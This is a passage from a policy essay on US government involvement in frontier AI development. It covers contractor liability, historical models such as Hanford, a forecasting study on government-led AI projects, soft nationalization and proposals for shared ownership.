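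The relatives could try to sue the lab. The lab might then use the defense from *Boyle*, the helicopter case, which covers products built to government specifications. That defense fits a general model poorly unless the Pentagon specified the feature that caused the harm. For example, if officials had required a model that rarely refuses, and it then obeyed an order that the ordinary version would have refused, the lab could argue that the government had chosen that behavior.

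A lab might also struggle to show that a model conformed to its specifications. An escape hatch either opens outward or doesn't, but a model may identify 99 houses correctly and get the next one wrong, so a court would have to decide whether an error rate can count as a specification.

The lab might more easily meet the defense's other condition, that it warned officials of dangers it knew about. The labs must forecast risks for the Pentagon, so a lab that had predicted this kind of error could show that officials knew about it. The forecasts could protect the labs much as the 1943 memorandum protected DuPont, so a lab has a legal reason to list every danger it can think of. That would make the forecasts more complete but not necessarily more useful.

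If the lab's model was running inside Palantir's software, the lab and Palantir could each blame the other or the officer who approved the strike. The companies' contracts may settle how they would share any damages, but those contracts are private.

The government could promise to cover the labs' liabilities, as it did for DuPont at Hanford. A 1958 law lets the Pentagon indemnify contractors for unusually hazardous work. No such promise to a frontier lab has been made public, though officials redacted so much of the labs' agreements that one could exist. Without an indemnity, a large enough accident could bankrupt a lab and leave the victims without compensation.

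### How the older models filled these gaps

Most of these gaps are familiar, and the government has filled them before:

| What is missing | Where the government found it before | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who can check the supplier | Chicago's scientists at Hanford, then research centers such as Aerospace | A permanent institution to pay for, which may be reluctant to criticize its sponsor |
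| Advisers who do not sell the product | The ban on research centers competing with industry, a lesson of Ramo-Wooldridge | Advisers must give up profitable work, so few companies want the job |
| A clear view of costs | Audits of the prime contractors | Paperwork and delay, which keep some companies away |
| Somebody certain to pay for harm | The Hanford indemnity | Taxpayers pay, and the company has less to fear |
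| Public rules that a contract cannot change | Telephone regulators and the antitrust decrees against AT&T | Long lawsuits, and regulators who never examined the research itself |

The older contractor models did much less to inform the public. People near Hanford waited about 40 years for records of what the plant had released in 1945. The state reporting laws could shorten that wait after an accident with a commercial AI model, but probably not if the model was running on a classified network.

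## How often has the government led projects like this, and will it lead this one?

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organization, asked eleven people how likely the US government was to lead the project that builds the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold. Their average answer, published in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, was 34%. The historical cases the institute had collected for them suggested a likelihood of 59%.

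### What the forecasters had to predict

The institute calls the system AIR-10. It would let leading research teams improve AI algorithms ten times as fast as they could without modern AI. In principle, one could test this by giving some teams ten weeks without AI and others one week with the new system. Judges would then compare the results without knowing which teams had used the system.

A project counts as government-led only if the government decides whether and when to start or stop developing the model, and acquires a copy of the finished model that it can use as it sees fit. A company may still train the model and keep its own copy.

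Regulation alone does not meet both conditions. A project would fail the second if the White House could halt a training run but never received the model, and it would fail the first if a law made a company hand over a model it had developed by itself. Hanford easily meets both, because the Army chose the number of reactors and took the plutonium. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements fail because the labs decide when to train their models.

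The participants had to assume that somebody in the United States develops AIR-10 by the end of 2035, so their forecasts do not account for the chance that nobody does.

### Thirty-five past innovations

The institute gathered 35 American innovations in five classes, each of which resembles advanced AI in some way:

| Class | Government-led share | Resemblance to advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of US output | 78% | It may need enormous sums |
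| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% | It is difficult and the payoff is uncertain |
| Dual-use technologies | 57% | It can do both good and harm |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% | Many industries would use it |
| Past AI developments | 23% | It continues the same line of research |

Governments tend to pay for projects that are too large or uncertain for companies, while companies build products that many customers will buy, and advanced AI fits both descriptions.

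The institute combined the classes using a linear regression, which estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the chance of government leadership across the 35 cases, then adds up the effects for a new technology that has all five features. If every class is equally relevant, the estimated chance is 59%, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%. The interval is wide partly because the sample is small. The model probably also has to extrapolate, since no past AI development is likely to have cost enough to count as a megaproject.

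### Why the forecasters went lower

Six of the participants were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy. Between them, the experts had experience at the Defense Department, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and the public sector divisions of two large AI companies. Everyone first made a private estimate, then saw the others' estimates and reasons under pseudonyms. After reviewing and discussing the historical data, they could revise their estimates but did not have to agree.

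Eight of the eleven raised their estimates because of the historical data, though most estimates did not change much. The first estimates accounted for about 90% of the variation in the final ones. The forecasters' final estimates averaged 28%, and the policy experts' averaged 40%.

Each person also gave a 90% confidence range for the answer an ideally informed forecaster would give, and these ranges averaged 11% to 61%. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the chance of a government project producing "transformative AI" at only 13%. Aschenbrenner, who predicted a government project by 2027 or 2028, was much more confident than either group.

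The participants went below 59% mostly because of how AI is developing now. Four expected the government to support private companies instead of leading, because of free-market principles or a lack of its own experts. Four thought AIR-10 might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government could organize a project. Three thought officials were more likely to acquire a system after a company had built it and its importance was obvious. However, three argued that the government might feel forced to lead if China seemed close to catching up.

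### Five forms a project could take

The participants divided the 34% among five kinds of project:

| Form | Chance | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more labs | 14% | Officials need not pick a winner | Rivals may cooperate badly |
| Contract with one private lab | 9% | The lab gains money and some legal protection | Officials must pick a winner, and Congress must pay |
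| Government laboratory | 4% | Officials could ban private work and hire the staff | Government labs are far behind in talent and computing power |
| Nationalization during development | 4% | A disaster could call for quick action | Employees might resign in protest |
| Legal compulsion of one lab | 3% | It would be a fast response to a rival's breakthrough | The labs already want to build the system |

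The consortium came first partly because the institute defined it broadly. Any two labs, public or private, could form one, and it might need only coordination from the government, without a large appropriation. The 35 past cases included no nationalizations.

The Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic is weak evidence for the last row, because officials wanted an existing model on different terms and did not order the company to build a new one.

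If the government did lead, the participants estimated a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would be in charge. National security would be the most likely reason for the project, and the Pentagon has a large budget. But the Energy Department has more supercomputers, and military control might exclude the foreign researchers the labs depend on. After the workshop, the institute checked its historical cases, and a simple average of the classes gave 77%.

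In October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). This is slight evidence that the intelligence agencies might lead a government AI project, though leading a task force is very different from running such a project.

### How far to trust the historical numbers

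With so few cases, small decisions matter a lot. In a class of ten, relabeling one innovation moves the share by ten percentage points. The institute also left out innovations developed partly or wholly abroad, including the steam engine and the Human Genome Project.

A separate exploratory study shows how much the choice of cases can change the answer. It counted 27.5 innovations from 1886 to 2023, using some of the same categories, and found that the US government had controlled 28% of them. But it included several international innovations that the institute excluded, which lowers the US government's share. The study also defined control differently, as the power to make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment.

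The study found more government control during the world wars and the Cold War (35%) than in peacetime (19%), and more in projects costing over $1 billion in today's money (38%) than in cheaper ones (24%). Both patterns are plausible, but the 38% comes from three projects out of eight, so relabeling one would change it to 25% or 50%.

A critic objected to the labels themselves. The study scored the airplane zero because the Wright brothers did not work for the government, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman later built aircraft for it during World War II. The study's author replied that the labels were approximations and that nobody knows which stage of development will matter most for AI. The critic answered that, by that reasoning, AI is already a private technology, because researchers invented neural networks with little government involvement.

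The critic has a good point, since the choice of which stage of development to compare can determine the answer. The institute's forecasting question partly avoids this problem by specifying the first system to pass a threshold, but somebody still had to choose an equivalent moment for each older technology.

Hanford is also hard to classify. The exploratory study treated everyone on the Manhattan Project as working for the government, whoever employed them, so DuPont's engineers would count as government workers. This helps explain its finding that contractors completed only 22% of the innovations the government controlled. The institute, by contrast, calls the Manhattan Project a consortium. Both labels put the government in charge, but neither shows how the Army, DuPont and the Chicago scientists divided the work.

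The megaprojects deserve less weight than the other classes. The argument for including them is that governments can afford things no company can, but a project costing 0.1% of US output would now cost around $30 billion, less than OpenAI's costs of $34 billion in 2025. The forecasters therefore had good reason to go below 59%, although eleven people are too few to establish that 34% is right.

### Control without a project

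AI governance researchers Cheng and Katzke expect the government to gain control of the labs one measure at a time as its security worries grow, a process they call soft nationalization. Officials could monitor a lab, restrict its customers, impose security rules, limit what it publishes or buy some of its shares. They would combine as many of these measures as a particular danger seemed to require, and take full ownership only as a last resort.

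Cheng and Katzke think a complete takeover is unlikely because AI is closely integrated into companies as large as Google and Microsoft. Seizing it would damage the rest of their business and provoke a long legal and political fight. A takeover might also be unnecessary, since a government that controls the military uses of a model and keeps it from China may not care who owns the company.

One reader replied that these obstacles would matter much less if the government became truly frightened of superintelligence. Cheng and Katzke answered that politicians would probably need several years to become that worried, and would try milder measures in the meantime. This is reasonable only if AI takes several years to become that frightening.

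The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from June 2026, describes three stages on the way to a takeover. The government first gains visibility into the labs' work, then requires its permission for some training or releases, and finally builds the labs into its own operations. By December 2026 there were examples of all three stages.

The government relied mostly on companies to share information voluntarily. The June executive order did not compel them to disclose information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the September safety accord binding.

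The export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came closer to a permission system. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly warned officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies could become informal regulators, because the labs need their computers and the government listens to them. It also found that the labs, cloud companies and officials had improvised a procedure for deciding whether a model should be released, because no settled one existed.

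The labs' work on classified networks is an example of the third stage. The Genesis Mission is a weaker example, because it mainly applies AI to scientific research. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to it across 278 projects by July. That averages about $18 million per project, far too little to build a frontier model.

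Government ownership was still only an idea. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quoted Trump as saying in June of the AI companies and the public, "You make them a partnership in this revolution." The next month, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) described Sam Altman's proposal that the leading companies give 5% of their shares to US sovereign funds. A 5% stake would give the public some of the profits but very little control.

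Others want a clearer choice between government and private control. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that should not belong to oligarchs. Adam Thierer opposes government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that every major technological revolution produces calls for political control.

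Soft nationalization describes 2026 better than a new Manhattan Project does, but the idea is hard to disprove because almost any new rule could count as another step. Some steps were also reversed when Commerce lifted its restrictions and a court canceled one of the two designations against Anthropic. The designations grew out of a dispute over contract terms more than a new danger from AI. None of these measures would make AIR-10 a government-led project under the institute's definition, since the labs still decided when to train.

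### Sharing the project more widely

An allied public-private partnership would divide the work and the benefits among friendly governments and companies. The usual model is Intelsat, a consortium founded in 1964 to build a worldwide network of communications satellites. Comsat, a private American company created by Congress, managed the network in its early years and held the largest share, while other countries' telecommunications bodies also invested. An "Intelsat for AI" could give allies a share of the system and some say in running it, while the United States led the partnership.

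Intelsat needed its foreign partners because an international call must reach a ground station in the other country. American labs can train models without help from most allied governments, so those governments would have less bargaining power. The exceptions are the few that host essential parts of the chip industry.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes relying on ordinary company ownership instead. One or more corporations would develop AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world, including in rival countries. Some shares could carry more votes than others, and the corporation might cap any one country's holding at, say, 20%. The host government could still block unsafe products or halt development, but it would promise not to seize the company or impose punitive taxes on it.

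Bostrom hopes that wide ownership would give powerful people everywhere a reason to defend the company's property rights, and rival countries less reason to race against it. He also argues that a widely owned company would be fairer than an American state project. On the Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything, he estimates that share ownership worldwide scores 0.90 to 0.92. An American project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because roughly 96% of the world's people would have none.

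The comparison is useful, but both numbers are terrible, and the Gini index does not measure accountability. Americans can vote out a president whether or not they own shares, while most people in poor countries could not afford enough shares to have any influence. Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf.

His strongest argument is that the present arrangement already resembles his model, while countries could take years to negotiate a new international body. Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public moves it closer to his model, though the founders will keep a majority of the votes on most matters. The US government has moved further from that model by threatening to compel Anthropic to supply its AI. That threat would give foreign investors reason to doubt a promise that the government would never take control.

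### Could the government still act in time?

In June 2026, The Cairo Review warned that AI able to improve itself without human help might be less than a year away. DuPont started the first Hanford reactor 21 months after signing its letter contract, with a wartime government paying every cost. The Commerce Department took 17 months just to award the contract for a small cybersecurity center.

Taking over an existing lab would be faster than building one, since the researchers and computers are already there. But the government would need the researchers to stay, and one workshop participant warned that many might resign if it nationalized their company.

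Officials can restrict AI models much faster than they can build them. The export restrictions cut off every customer's access to two models almost at once, while no agency has started a project to build a frontier model. Faster AI progress therefore makes a government-led AIR-10 less likely and sudden restrictions more likely. A frightening new capability could change this by persuading Congress to spend far more, but a company might build the system before the money arrived.

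Faster progress would also weaken the White House's 30-day review of new models, because a lab could keep using a model internally during the review. If the model made research ten times faster, the lab would make about ten months of normal progress in those 30 days, and it might have a better model before officials finished testing the first.
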